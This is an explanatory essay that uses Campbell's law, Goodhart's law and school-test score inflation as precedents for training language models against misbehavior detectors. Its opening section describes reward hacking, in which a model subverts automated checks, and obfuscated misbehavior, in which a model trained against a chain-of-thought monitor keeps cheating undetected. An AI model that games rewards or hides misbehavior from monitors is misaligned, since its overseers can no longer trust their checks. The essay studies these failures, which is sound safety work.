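# Campbell's law and obfuscated gradients as precedents for training against misbehavior detectors

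## Measures, pressure and detectors: the basic ideas

Campbell's law is the claim that the more heavily people rely on a number to make decisions, the less trustworthy it becomes and the more damage it does. The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed it in the 1970s, and his examples included crime statistics and school tests. Computer scientists ran into a related problem in the 2010s, when defenses that seemed to protect image-recognition programs failed against attackers who had studied how the defenses worked. AI developers now face a version of the same problem, because they build programs that detect misbehavior in language models and can also train the models to get good marks from those programs.

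### One test without stakes, one with prizes

Between 1989 and 2009, teachers in one large American school district had little to gain or lose from their pupils' test scores. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked the district's files to tax records for about a million children to find out whether the teachers who raised scores most also did their pupils lasting good. They used a measure called "value-added", which is a teacher's estimated effect on test scores after allowing for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds. It predicted pupils' later outcomes well. One school year with a teacher one standard deviation above average (better than roughly five in six colleagues) raised the share of pupils in college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from a base of 37%. At age 28, those pupils earned 1.3% more.

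The Nation's *Teachers Matter. Now What?* pointed out that the district did not use the scores to evaluate or pay teachers. It also cited a footnote in which the economists reported that a few of the highest-scoring teachers already had results consistent with manipulation. They warned that if manipulation spread once the scores counted, value-added could lose its predictive power.

A randomized trial in Kenya shows what can happen when scores do count. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, followed 100 primary schools. In 50 randomly chosen schools, a Dutch charity offered teachers prizes such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary, if their pupils did well on the government's district exams. The charity also gave pupils in all 100 schools its own exam, with no prize attached. In the program's second year, pupils in the prize schools scored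 about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the government exam than pupils in the other schools, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile. On the charity's exam, the difference was close to zero. Teachers in the prize schools turned up no more often and set no more homework, but headmasters reported more test-preparation sessions.

The Kenyan result is weaker than it looks, because both estimates were imprecise and Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out that the two gains were equal. The exams also differed in format. The government's was almost all multiple choice, while the charity's was mostly fill-in-the-blank. Kenya's exams were also different from the American district's tests, so the two studies together are an illustration rather than an experiment on a single test.

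They do supply most of the vocabulary. A *measure* is a number or verdict that stands in for an *underlying quality* nobody can observe directly, here what pupils have learned. *Optimization pressure* is any process that changes behavior so as to improve the measure, such as the Kenyan prizes. *Score inflation* is the amount by which a rise in scores exceeds the rise in the underlying quality. An *audit test* is a second test of the same subject, with little or nothing at stake, that researchers use to check gains on the first. The charity's exam served as one.

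### Campbell, Goodhart and the popular version

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) discussed how governments find out whether their programs work. He offered "pessimistic laws" about any quantitative social indicator. The more people use such an indicator for decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

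These are separate claims, though later writers usually treat them as one law. One is that the indicator loses its validity, so a high score no longer means what it used to. The other is that the activity behind the indicator gets worse. Either can happen alone. A clerk who alters exam results after the fact makes the scores invalid without changing what happens in the classroom. A teacher who drops history to make room for mathematics distorts the schooling, even if the mathematics scores are accurate. Campbell thought that achievement tests suffered both kinds of harm once scores became the goal of teaching. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal and claimed the laws only "for the U.S. scene", though he suspected that they applied more widely.

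The British economist Charles Goodhart came to his own law through central banking, as he recalled in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997). Around 1970, at the Bank of England, he estimated a formula for how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The formula looked stable for a narrow definition of money, M1, and for a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred the broad one as its main measure of monetary conditions. Within a couple of years, the formula broke down for broad money but kept working for M1. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the formula that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's chosen indicator.

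Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the original wording: a regularity that economists have observed in their statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This can happen without anyone cheating. In Goodhart's view, much of the British breakdown came from a reform that removed direct limits on bank lending and set the banks competing for deposits with higher interest rates. The formula described how people behaved under the old rules, so it fit less well once the rules changed.

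A third wording, the one most people know, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, notes that she was discussing examination results at that point.

The three statements make different predictions. Campbell predicts that more use of a measure brings more pressure and more distortion. Goodhart says that a regularity tends to collapse, and Strathern says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Read literally, Strathern's sentence rules out targets that remain fairly good measures, but such targets exist. Campbell's version is the safer guide because it draws attention to how much pressure a measure is under and how much it can withstand.

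Writers disagree mildly about whether Campbell or Goodhart had the idea first. Goodhart's footnote dates from 1975 and Campbell's paper from 1976, but Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim and Garrabrant think that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell before Goodhart. Jeff Rodamar, in a 2018 article on this question, traced versions of Campbell's idea to 1969. Campbell's *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, written for lectures in 1971 and printed in a journal in 1991, already contains the central idea. He argued that elections need elaborate safeguards because votes matter to governments, and that opinion surveys would run into the same troubles as soon as governments began to act on them. Campbell therefore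 probably has the better claim to the idea, regardless of whose famous formulation came first.

### Classifiers, gradients and rewards

A *classifier* is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Most classifiers first compute a score and then compare it with a cutoff. Consider a toy spam filter that counts the exclamation marks in a message, *x*, and the links, *y*, and computes

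score = 0.5*x* + 3*y*.

Each extra exclamation mark raises the score by 0.5, and each extra link raises it by 3. The *gradient* of the score is the list of those rates, (0.5, 3). A spammer who knows the gradient can tell that removing a link lowers the score six times as much as removing an exclamation mark. For image classifiers and language models, the list is far longer, and a computer calculates it automatically.

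Developers use gradients to train such programs. The 0.5 and the 3 in the toy filter are *weights*, adjustable numbers that determine how the program behaves, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a computer measures the program's error on examples, works out how the error would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient of the error.

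Repeating this step many times is called *gradient descent*. An attacker can run the same calculation on the input, holding the weights fixed and changing the pixels of a photograph little by little until the classifier gets it wrong. The result is an *adversarial example*, an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Some defenses spoil the gradients the attacker needs, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist. This property is called *obfuscated gradients*, and it makes a defense look stronger than it is.

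Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical *reward*, and training shifts the model's weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. Because training is based on the reward, not on what the developer wanted, it can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes coding exercises in which a model had to make a set of automatic checks pass and sometimes did so by subverting them.

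Many recent models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called the *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. In OpenAI's exercises, the model's chain of thought often described a plan to cheat quite explicitly, so the researchers could look for such plans in the text.

### What a detector takes in and puts out

A *misbehavior detector* is a program that scores another model for signs of misbehavior. It can use the model's answers, its chain of thought, a log of its actions, or the numbers its network computes internally. Choosing a cutoff turns the score into a yes-or-no flag. A *monitor* works on text and is often a second language model with written instructions. A *probe* is usually a small classifier that works on the internal numbers. A *lie detector* is a monitor or probe that looks for false statements. When OpenAI used GPT-4o as a monitor, it caught far more cheating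 with both the chain of thought and the actions than with the actions alone.

Two rates measure how well a detector works. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and misbehaves in 20 of them. The detector flags 18 of the 20, so its *true positive rate* is 18/20, or 90%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless answers, so its *false positive rate* is 49/980, or 5%. Even at this low rate, 49 of the 67 flagged answers are false alarms, because harmless answers are so much more common. A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more misbehavior.

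The developer then trains the model to avoid flags, and in a fresh batch of 1,000 answers the count falls from 67 to 52. Perhaps the model now misbehaves only twice, the detector catches both cases, and the other 50 flags are false alarms. Or perhaps the model still misbehaves 20 times, the detector catches only 3 of the cases, and the other 49 flags are false alarms. In the second case, the true positive rate has dropped from 90% to 15%, and the model shows *obfuscated misbehavior*, which continues after training but no longer triggers the detector. The developer cannot tell the two cases apart from the flag count, and needs a *held-out measure*, one that played no part in training and is used only to check the result, like the charity's exam in Kenya.

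### Observing, selecting and training

How much pressure a detector comes under depends on what the developer does with its output.

A developer who only *observes* runs a detector but does not reward the model when the detector finds nothing wrong. OpenAI used its monitor this way while training a model. The monitor's verdicts led the team to notice two reward hacks that had spread to nearly all of the training tasks, and the team fixed the bugs that had made them possible.

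*Selecting* means choosing among finished candidates, for instance releasing whichever of five trained models draws the fewest flags. Chetty and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing teachers in the bottom 5% by value-added with average ones. If schools knew each teacher's true value-added, this would raise pupils' lifetime income by about $250,000 per classroom in present value. With estimates from three years of test scores, the gain would be $185,000, because some of the teachers ranked at the bottom would be unlucky rather than bad. Selecting on an imperfect measure therefore loses some of the benefit even if nobody reacts to the measure. Teachers may well react, though, and the economists said the policy would be useful only if value-added stayed about as informative once schools acted on it. A finished AI model can't react to being passed over, because the developer's choice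 doesn't change its weights.

*Training* on a measure means using it to shape the candidate. The detector's score becomes part of the reward, and over thousands of small steps the weights move toward whatever lowers that score, whether or not it also reduces the misbehavior. This generally applies the most pressure of the three. OpenAI also tried this, by penalizing a model whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

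OpenAI advised other developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. It is harder to settle whether that advice should cover every detector and every amount of pressure, because experiments on language models are recent and few. School testing and adversarial machine learning have faced the same problem for longer, and some of their measures held up while others failed. Developers who are considering training a model against a detector can look to these fields for precedents.

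## The cases behind Campbell's law

Campbell took most of his evidence from other researchers' studies of police departments, government offices, schools and factories, but he opened by comparing voting figures and census data in Chicago. The city's elections had elaborate precautions against fraud, while the census had few safeguards, which people could easily have evaded. Yet the public trusted the census and was suspicious of the voting figures. Campbell thought the public was right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. For decades they had even neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each census.

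### Crimes solved and clients placed

In a 1966 book, the sociologist Jerome Skolnick described how some police departments responded to pressure to raise their *clearance rate*, the share of crimes they solved. Officers sometimes failed to record a complaint, or recorded it only after they had solved the crime. This was hard to check because nobody else kept a list of complaints. Plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter punishment, also helped raise the rate. A burglar caught in the act could shorten his sentence by also confessing to old, unsolved burglaries.

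A police department's clearance rate can rise without the police catching any more burglars. Suppose a department has recorded 100 burglaries and solved 20 of them, a clearance rate of 20%. If officers had left 20 of the unsolved burglaries unrecorded, the rate would be 20/80, or 25%. If instead a burglar already in custody confessed to 20 of the unsolved burglaries, the rate would be 40/100, or 40%.

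Skolnick believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. If so, the police had closed cases while the real thieves were still free. Campbell gives no count of false confessions, but he is more confident about the effect of President Nixon's campaign against crime. Citing three studies from 1972, he writes that its main effect was to corrupt the crime figures, because police recorded fewer crimes and moved others into less serious categories.

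When supervisors at a government employment office judged staff by how many cases they handled, staff held quick interviews that did little to get people into work. When supervisors counted placements instead, staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a practice known as "creaming". Placements were much closer to the office's purpose than interviews were, but counting them still rewarded staff for choosing the wrong clients, even when the records were entirely accurate.

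### The Texarkana contracts

Around 1970, American school districts began hiring outside contractors to teach and paying them by results. Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, reported that nearly 100 districts had tried such contracts for reading and mathematics. In one example from a January 1971 column (Albert Shanker Institute, 1971), a contractor would receive $100 for each student who made a year's progress in reading within one semester.

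In Texarkana, contractors brought teaching machines and individual lessons to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's score rose on an achievement test. They taught the children the answers to questions that would be on the final test.

The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and that they had delivered it. Campbell recognized this as the philosophical position that a concept means only the procedure used to measure it. On that view, scores could not be inflated, because there would be no reading ability separate from the score. Most people still considered the affair a scandal. They had not settled the harder issue of whether contractors could coach children on similar questions from other tests.

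Campbell had also heard rumors of tricks with the baseline test. A contractor could give it in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains looked larger, or could teach only the children who had scored lowest. The second trick relies on regression to the mean. A score depends partly on luck, and the lowest scorers have, on average, had bad luck on the day, so their scores tend to rise on the next test. A child who usually scores 40 might get 32 on a bad morning and 40 again in the spring, and the contractor would collect payment for eight points of progress without having taught anything.

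### Nails and bodies

Soviet planners could usefully summarize a factory's output by its total value, total weight or number of items, but each measure distorted production once it became the official target. Factories with a value target made a single product to avoid stopping work to retool. Those with a weight target made their heaviest item, which in a nail factory meant the largest nails. When the target was the number of items, nail factories made the smallest nails. Changing the target changed which goods were scarce, but the country still had too few of the goods it needed and too many that nobody needed.

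Quotas could also hold good factories back. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), an article about targets in English health care, explains that planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. A sensible director beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because a very good year would bring an impossible target the following year.

The last of Campbell's cases began as an attempt to improve a measure. Early in the American war in Vietnam, the US and South Vietnamese militaries gave out unbelievably large estimates of enemy casualties that nobody could verify. The "body count" replaced these estimates. It included only bodies the enemy had left on the battlefield, so it would understate the losses, but someone could check it.

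Commanders soon used the count to judge individual battalions as well as the progress of the war. Higher officers pressed those in the field for high counts, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside or instead of gaining territory. People of both sexes and many ages took part in the guerrilla war, which made it hard to tell who was an enemy. Campbell blamed the pressure for high counts for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the 1968 massacre at My Lai, where American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers. He cites no source for the link, and a reporting system is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the case does show a limit of verifiable measures, because an inspector could confirm the number of bodies without learning whether the dead were combatants, and a unit could raise the number by killing civilians.

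The responses in these cases fall into four kinds, which overlap somewhat.

| Response | Examples | What a check of the records would find |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying the record | Police leave out complaints or downgrade crimes | Errors, if someone else has kept a record |
| Choosing easy cases | Employment staff serve the clients who need least help | Nothing wrong |
| Shifting effort | Factories make only large nails; contractors teach the test questions | Nothing wrong |
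| Harming the process itself | Burglars earn shorter sentences with extra confessions; soldiers kill civilians | Often nothing wrong |

Auditing the same numbers more carefully therefore helps mainly with the first kind. Catching the others requires information the measure leaves out, such as which clients the staff turned away.

### Campbell's remedies and Ridgway's doubt

Campbell wanted governments to keep measuring. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence, and he asked his colleagues to find out how people had uncovered corruption so that future programs could include the same protections. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered the problem. In a later study of performance contracts, the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog. Outsiders are useful because they don't share the reward. In the Soviet Union,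 by contrast, the officials who supervised a factory wanted the same good figures as its director, and Bevan and Hood report that they often ignored or even encouraged the manipulation.

Campbell also advised researchers to evaluate programs and never individual people. He thought this was morally right, but also admitted to some cowardice, since staff and clients could sabotage a study that threatened their interests. He wanted evaluators to systematically collect the opinions of staff, clients, families and local observers. If these contradicted the numbers, evaluators should treat the numbers as suspect until they understood why. He pointed out that laboratory meters often go wrong, and that scientists notice because they already have some idea of what the reading should be.

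Finally, Campbell hoped that using several indicators, all admittedly imperfect, would reduce the problem, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway, who wrote about performance measures in 1956, doubted it. The accounting professor James Martin, in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, summarizes Ridgway's article, which begins with the failures of single measures. In one example, investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month. Toward the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting.

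Ridgway thought that using several measures would create a new difficulty, because each worker would have to guess whether extra effort on one was worth the loss on another. Workers could also relieve the pressure to improve in one area by slackening in another. An organization can prevent this by combining the measures into a single weighted score, so that a loss in one area counts against a gain in another. But when the US Air Force used a combined score, the results included low morale, hostility between crews and distorted communication.

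Ridgway objects to giving people several targets at once, but this doesn't show that several measures are as easy to fool as one. An evaluator who uses five indicators to find out whether a program worked isn't asking anyone to trade them off, so Campbell's hope may still be justified if the indicators serve only as checks. In practice, it is difficult to keep them that way. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway's most quoted point is that people tend to read even a measure meant purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job.

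### What makes an indicator resistant

Campbell named the census and the cost-of-living index as relatively immune to distortion and suggested that researchers study how institutions produce them. The census is a doubtful example because, by his own account of Chicago, people hadn't tampered with it because it had little effect on anything, so nobody knew whether they would if it mattered more. The cost-of-living index is a better example, since he lists it among the indicators that already played a regular part in political decisions. He doesn't explain why it resisted distortion, but a plausible reason is that the people who collect the prices gain nothing from a high or low figure, and no single shop can change a national average much.

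This fits Bevan and Hood's view that manipulation depends on motive and opportunity. They studied the English health service, where the government published a "star rating" for each hospital and ambulance organization from 2001. About 50 kinds of targets fed into the rating. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs, which gave them a motive. They also had the opportunity, because their organizations supplied much of the data and nobody audited it systematically.

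The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, hardly anyone on an English waiting list had waited over a year for a hospital bed, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

In 2004–05, hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but in independent surveys only 77% of patients said so. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, which suggests that part of the improvement was real. A third of ambulance services had altered their recorded response times to meet the eight-minute target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target. As a result, at least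 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the overall gain was genuine. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, has "no doubt" that the targets worked, because waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". Both can be right about waiting times, since a target can really improve what it measures while doing damage elsewhere. The star rating was broad, but that did not prevent such damage, and a separate study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

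Sidorkin (2016), in *Campbell's Law and the Ethics of Immensurability*, looks for the cause of Campbell's law in the settings where it operates. He observes that Campbell never explained why the law holds and drew all his examples from outside the market, in places such as schools, the army and government offices. In his account, teachers and pupils depend on trust and unspoken obligations. Measurement, he argues, gives teachers a reason to cheat and weakens the code of honor that used to restrain them. He would therefore separate data from decisions by having researchers interpret the figures before anyone acts on them.

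Sidorkin's evidence for this is thin. He argues that if people were simply corrupt, cheating would have been more common before anyone measured them, and he sees no sign that it was. But people who have no score to raise have no reason to cheat on it. Texarkana fits his account only in part. It was a school program, but the contractors were paid by results from the start, so they had no older code of their own for measurement to weaken. The simpler explanation, that they had a motive and an opportunity to cheat, covers their case and most of the others.

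Opportunity depends partly on how much people know about the measure. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A public inquiry recommended that statisticians monitor deaths among doctors' patients, and when they tested the method on old records, they found that it would have identified Shipman in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him if he had known the threshold. He seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so he would probably have kept the number of deaths just below the threshold. The test made the method look better than it would have been in use, because Shipman had not known that anyone would analyze his patients' deaths this way.

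Bevan and Hood suggest leaving some details of the monitoring uncertain. For example, drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on or what speed triggers it. They also recommend regular audits of the data and random visits by inspectors who talk to staff. At a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol with very high death rates, staff were distressed by what was happening, and a visitor might have learned of the problem sooner than a statistician. Bevan and Hood expect these measures to reduce manipulation but not end it.

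## School test gains that a second test did not show

The Texarkana scandal was easy to recognize because the contractors had taught children the answers to questions on the final test. A gradual rise in a whole district's scores is harder to interpret, because it could mean that teachers taught more mathematics or that they got better at preparing pupils for one particular test. In 1990, researchers tried to distinguish between these explanations by giving pupils in one American district a test that their schools no longer used.

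### The test a district had dropped

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district gave its pupils a commercial multiple-choice test every spring and published each school's median score. It used a test that the researchers call Test C until 1986, then switched in 1987 to Test B, which had a similar format.

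The district reported scores as *grade equivalents*, which give the grade and month in which a typical American pupil does equally well. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade. The district tested at about that time, so 3.7 was the national average. A school year counts as ten months, so a score of 4.3 was six months ahead.

| Median school's score | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C again, 1990 |
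|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Published mathematics scores fell by about half a year when the schools began using Test B, and had recovered by 1990. But when the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools that year, the median school scored about four months lower than it had on the same test in 1986.

The gap between the two tests in 1990 was wider than the table shows, because Test C's publisher had set its national average seven years before Test B's, and the average had become harder to reach since then. Against newer national figures for Test C, the median school scored 3.7, which was exactly average. On Test B, the only one of the two that counted, it was six months ahead of the national average.

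The median school had also scored 3.7 in 1987, when Test B was new to everyone. The two tests use different scales, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that pupils' mathematics stayed about average for three years while the published score rose by six months. The 4.25 from 1986 was probably inflated too, because Test C was the test that counted then, so the later fall to 3.83 doesn't prove that pupils knew less mathematics than before.

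Some schools had much larger gaps than the median. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Only five did better on Test C, none by much more than three months. Part of this spread comes from Test B's scale, which is stretched at the top, but the highest-scoring schools had also moved further ahead each year.

### Effort, difficulty and a changing population

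Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a *parallel form* of Test B, a version with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the district's testing. If pupils were not trying hard on the researchers' tests, they should have done worse on the parallel form as well. Their median mathematics score was at the 78th percentile both times. The median fell from the 57th to the 55th percentile in reading and rose from the 61st to the 63rd in vocabulary.

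This check also bears on whether pupils had simply memorized the questions on the district's version of Test B. If they had, they should have scored lower on the parallel form, which had new questions. The researchers admit that they can't fully separate the possible influences, because pupils might have tried less but gained from the recent practice. The group was also small and stronger than average. Still, about 750 pupils took both Test B and Test C in 1990, and their median in mathematics was 16 percentile points lower on Test C. Lack of effort could explain a gap that large only if practice had hidden an equally large loss on the parallel form.

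The researchers also made a second comparison, which largely avoids the problem that Test C may have covered topics the schools no longer taught. They wrote an alternate test to match the content of Test B and the district's curriculum, but with different kinds of questions, including some that asked pupils to write their own answers. Because such questions are harder, they first gave the alternate test in two other districts that did not prepare pupils for Test B the way the study district did, and used the results to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. After this adjustment, pupils in the study district averaged 15 percentile points lower on the alternate test than on Test B in mathematics (the 46th percentile instead of the 61st) and 7 points lower in reading.

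Changes in minority enrollment between 1986 and 1990 couldn't have caused the overall decline on Test C, because average minority enrollment in the sample hardly changed. Schools where it had grown did tend to lose somewhat more ground. The researchers had expected score inflation to be worst among low-scoring minority pupils, but they found almost no sign of this when they compared schools.

The reading results are less consistent. Scores dropped by eight months when Test B was introduced and never recovered. In 1990, after the researchers adjusted for the newer national figures, the median school did about equally well on both tests, although the average across schools was about three months lower on Test C. Scores on Test B had barely risen since 1987, so there was little recent gain to question. Yet reading scores on Test C had fallen by four months since 1986, much as in mathematics,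 and scores were also lower on the alternate test. The researchers had expected a clearer result in mathematics because national data already pointed to more inflation there.

The district study makes a good case that Test B overstated how much mathematics pupils knew, but it is weaker evidence about why. The researchers inferred from the scores that teachers were concentrating on material specific to Test B, and they did not observe lessons for this comparison. They also described the testing program only as "perceived as high-stakes", without listing any rewards or penalties.

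### State tests beside a national one

Researchers studying whole states could use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal testing program, instead of bringing back an old test. Teachers have little to gain from preparing a class for NAEP, because it tests only samples of pupils in certain years and publishes no results for individual pupils or schools. It can also cover far more material than an ordinary exam, because each pupil answers only some of the questions.

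In Kentucky, mathematics scores rose quickly on a state test introduced in 1992. *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004) compared the rise with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). From 1992 to 1996, the share of fourth-graders who reached the "proficient" level rose from 5% to 14% on the state test and from 13% to 16% on NAEP. In eighth grade, the share rose from 13% to 28% on the state test and from 14% to 16% on NAEP.

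A change of a few percentage points means more near 0% than near 50%, so the researchers converted these figures to a measure called Cohen's *h*. For a share that rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂,

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₂ − 2 arcsin √*p*₁.

The fourth-grade gain was 0.32 on the state test and 0.08 on NAEP, a ratio of about four. In eighth grade the ratio was about six. These ratios are imprecise because neither NAEP gain was statistically distinguishable from zero, and dividing by a small, uncertain number gives an unstable result. The finding that the state gains were much larger is more secure than either ratio.

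The most famous gains were in Texas, where pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school. The scores also affected the evaluation, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the TAAS with gains on NAEP using *effect sizes*, which divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation. For comparison, putting pupils in small rather than large classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

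Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, close to the national trend.

| State, grade and subject | Years | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 mathematics | 1992–96 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
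| Kentucky, grade 8 mathematics | 1992–96 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Maine, grade 4 mathematics | 1992–96 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Maine, grade 8 mathematics | 1992–96 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Texas, grade 4 reading | 1994–98 | 0.31–0.49 | 0.13–0.15 |

The Kentucky figures are values of *h* and the others are effect sizes, so the fair comparison is across each row, not between states.

Some of the Texas improvement was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. Gains on the TAAS were much larger, though testing schedules meant they covered 1994 to 1998. In eighth-grade mathematics, Texas improved only slightly more than the country on NAEP, but its TAAS gains were very large.

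The choice of test mattered most for the gap between white pupils and pupils of color. On NAEP, white fourth-graders in Texas were one standard deviation ahead of Black fourth-graders in reading in 1998, and the gap had grown slightly since 1994. On the TAAS, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk substantially, so officials who relied on that test would have believed they were solving the problem. Klein and colleagues point out that some pupils had nearly reached the maximum TAAS score, which would narrow the gap artificially. But a ceiling would also hold down the overall gains, so it can't explain why they were so large.

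Low effort on NAEP is also a poor explanation. It would lower scores in every year, but it would affect the trend only if pupils tried less and less over time, and Klein and colleagues saw no reason to expect that. Changes in who took the tests probably raised Texas's average, if anything, because the state was leaving more pupils with disabilities out of NAEP and holding more pupils back a grade.

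### Inflation or a different syllabus?

NAEP and a state test don't cover exactly the same things. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argued that pupils would naturally improve more on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a generic one, and that the comparison by Klein and colleagues was too simple to prove inflation. The title refers to a second RAND report, also published in 2000, in which David Grissmer and colleagues found that Texas did better on NAEP than most states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds. The two reports can both be right, because a state can score well for its population while its own test exaggerates its progress.

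Education Week (2008) discussed a similar objection, that the results differ only because state and national standards differ, and Daniel Koretz's reply that aligning tests with standards does not protect against score inflation. Teachers and administrators learn which topics come up regularly and adjust their lessons, and pupils then struggle on a slightly different test that covers more of the same subject. On this view, a test can match the curriculum perfectly and still overstate what pupils have learned, because it covers only part of the curriculum.

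Whether the gains were genuine depends on what Texans wanted to learn from the scores. Pupils did get better at what the TAAS asked of them, but if Texans wanted to know whether children could read better, the improvement should also have appeared on another reasonable reading test. Klein and colleagues asked how different "reading" and "math" could be in Texas from the rest of the country. But they also quoted a warning from Robert Linn, one of the researchers in the 1991 district study, that diverging trends do "not prove that NAEP is right".

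Kentucky is a harder case for the mismatch argument. According to Lee and colleagues, the state reportedly based its mathematics test on the framework behind NAEP, so the intended content was similar. But the formats differed, because Kentucky had dropped multiple-choice questions by 1996 while NAEP still used many of them. Such a large change also makes the state's 1996 scores hard to compare with those from 1992, and could account for some of the apparent gain. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers in the state, who credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

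Brian Jacob's 2007 paper *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* compared trends in several states and found considerable score inflation, even where the testing systems were quite different. For Texas, Jacob, an economist, also analyzed pupils' results on individual TAAS and NAEP questions. Some obvious differences between the exams, such as NAEP's open-response questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain the larger TAAS gains. Differences in the skills and question formats tested explained the extra improvement among fourth-graders, but not among eighth-graders.

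The fourth-grade result fits both arguments. Education Next would expect pupils to improve most on the skills in their state's curriculum, and Koretz would expect the same if teachers had narrowed their lessons to suit the test. The eighth-grade result is harder to explain by a mismatch between the tests, because the TAAS gains remained unusually large even after Jacob accounted for differences in skills and formats.

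### In defense of the Texas test

Klein and colleagues had also tested about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the TAAS usually did well on the researchers' science and mathematics tests too, but schools' average scores on the TAAS had little or no relationship to their averages on the other tests. The *correlation* between these averages ranged from −0.07 to 0.21, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The researchers' own tests correlated far more strongly with each other, at 0.71 to 0.88. Schools with more poor pupils had lower averages on the researchers' tests, as is usual, but not on the TAAS.

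In *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, Lorence showed that these 20 schools were unusual. He used results from 258 schools and more than 74,000 pupils in a Texas city where pupils took both the TAAS and the Stanford-9, a commercial test with few consequences for teachers. For fifth-graders, the correlation between schools' averages on the two tests was 0.81 in both reading and mathematics. Across the state, schools with more poor pupils had clearly lower TAAS averages in every grade. Klein and colleagues had warned against generalizing from their 20 schools, and Lorence's results, which come from a much larger data set, should replace that part of their study.

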